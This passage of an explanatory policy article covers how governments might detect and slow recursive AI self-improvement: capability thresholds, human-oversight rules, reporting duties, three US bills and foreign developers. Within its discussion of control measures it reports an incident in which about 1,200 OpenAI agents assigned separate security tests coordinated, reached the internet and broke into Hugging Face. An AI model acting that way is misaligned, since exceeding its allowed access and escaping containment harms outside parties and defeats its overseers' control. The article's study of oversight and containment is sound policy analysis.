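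They also suggest a much longer wait, under which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. In the long run, they would ideally limit risk itself, with independent assessors checking, for example, that a company causes less than a 1 percent risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe per month. Even that limit would allow a total risk of about 11 percent over a year. Nobody knows how to measure the probability that assessors would have to estimate, whereas an auditor can count chips. For this reason Lifland prefers compute limits for now, while Amodei would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

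### Where does routine automation end?

Rules that apply only to dangerous self-improvement need a way to recognise it. Anthropic set a threshold for itself in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links a model's abilities to the safeguards the company must have. In the March 2025 version, a model crosses the threshold if it can cause "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic defined this as a year in which the effective training compute of the world's best model grows as much as it did in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Anthropic put that average at about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

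The policy also counted projected growth, because a company that waited for a full year of data might notice a runaway too late. But total growth doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from AI and how much from more chips. Outsiders also can't calculate that growth without the company's records. And a company can revise its own policy, as Anthropic has since done.

Another approach is to look at how a company has set up its research. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. A model that suggests faster code is part of routine automation if an engineer reviews each change. The same model would be part of recursive self-improvement, even by Anthropic's narrow definition,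 if it chose the experiments, trained its successor and handed over the work without anyone checking.

An inspector could find out who approves a training run without waiting for months of benchmark scores. But a person who approves thousands of changes a day may understand very few of them, so a rule that required only human approval could be easy to satisfy and achieve little.

Governments need information from inside the companies for either approach. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, make this the first of three priorities, ahead of ways to constrain a runaway and preparations for its effects. The paper, published in September, has authors from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They suggest that companies report:

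- how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, which would help economists estimate r
- what share of research contributions comes from AI, and how fast algorithmic efficiency is rising
- who decides whether a new model may do more of the company's research, and what has gone wrong when AI did it

Auditors might also work permanently inside the companies, as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants. None of this would require companies to publish their methods, or stop them from doing so.

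For the second priority, Chan and colleagues suggest limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period, and ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre. They also want companies to run some AI researchers on networks with no outside connection. They cite an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to do security tests separately coordinated, got onto the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A government could abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

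Their estimates also show why governments would need to prepare in advance. If AI did all AI research, r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, and most legislatures need longer than that to hold a hearing and draft a bill.

### Three bills in Congress

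American lawmakers had put forward three major proposals by December 4, 2026, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The table draws on the comparison in Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
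| Main sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main safety requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | A company needs approval to release an advanced model | No binding federal safety standards |
| Direct limit on self-improvement | Yes | No | No |
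| Status | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor | New bill with no Republican sponsor | Revised version of a bill from July |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to slow the loop. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also limit the inputs to developing frontier models, presumably including chips, and require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, so a company couldn't avoid the tests by keeping a model private.

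*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) outlines legislation that would include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. Chan and colleagues estimate that a runaway could make AI progress ten times as fast in that time.

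Requiring approval for each release, as the MONITOR Act would, doesn't limit what a company does with a model it never releases. It could even widen the gap between internal and public models that worries Patel, because it would make release harder. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the original FRONTIER Act had support from both parties when Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it on July 23 with four cosponsors. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. The revised bill's tests could reveal that a model is good at AI research, but the bill doesn't limit how fast AI development can proceed.

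A narrower proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop later models on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. It responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for ways to control the pace of automated AI development. A blueprint that one frontier developer released in June also proposed official measurement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the blueprint would also have stopped states from making their own rules.

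AI companies' support for regulation has been uneven. In June, Amodei proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that independent testers check advanced models for four dangers, including automated AI research, and that the government be able to block deployment. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, and thought it might make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Amodei's November principles are much stricter. They would let the government block a company from training a model or using it internally. They would also leave states free to go further in most areas, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

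### Developers the rules don't reach

An American company behind the frontier could escape most of a waiting period. It could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has been public since early November, and use copies of it for AI research with published methods. Amodei's rule applies to models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones, so it wouldn't cover Kimi once better models were available. Patel's 90-day wait would also soon end. The company would have to wait only when it trained a model good enough to count as a new advance. Compute limits would cover the company from the start if they applied to every large data centre rather than only to a list of leading developers. Neither waiting periods nor compute limits would catch someone who found an algorithm that ran on a handful of chips.

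Foreign developers are harder to deal with, because a wait that binds only American companies could quickly use up America's lead. Patel's rule would make an American company wait 90 days after releasing a model before using it for research. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, the model was 64 days behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. A Chinese developer that stayed 64 days behind could start using an equally good model to develop its successor 26 days before the American company could. The true gap between the models may be larger than 64 days, because open-weight models do worse on private tests.

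Lifland and colleagues expect pacing in the United States to slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. Slower American research would also produce fewer published algorithms for them to use. How much this would slow China depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American work, which is disputed. A developer that mostly makes its own discoveries would keep its pace and could catch up.

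Export controls are meant to deprive such a developer of chips, so that it can read the same papers but not fully use them. Amodei wants the United States to keep these controls while it seeks cooperation with China on safety, and he supports three bills on chips. The controls fit well with free publication but, like compute limits at home, they matter less if AI researchers can replace experiments. They also do nothing about the chips a country already has or can make.

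Lifland doubts that any domestic policy can provide enough time, because making superintelligence safe may take many years and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and believes that careful development can make the risks very small. They disagree mostly about how long it will take to learn to control very capable AI. Domestic limits and a modest lead might suffice if it takes a year or two, but not if it takes ten.

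In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause development, but said that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part, Scientific American reported. Governments could reach an agreement that, unlike MIRI's draft treaty, doesn't restrict publication, but each side would need to check how the other used its data centres. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop those checks now, along with ways to share reports of incidents and early signs of a runaway.

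Their third priority, adaptation, doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation. Governments can fund medical defences against engineered viruses, write emergency plans and put legal limits on their own use of AI, whoever runs the loop and wherever the algorithms came from. But these preparations are slow. AI might design a vaccine as quickly as a virus, but people would still have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one patient at a time while the virus spread by itself.
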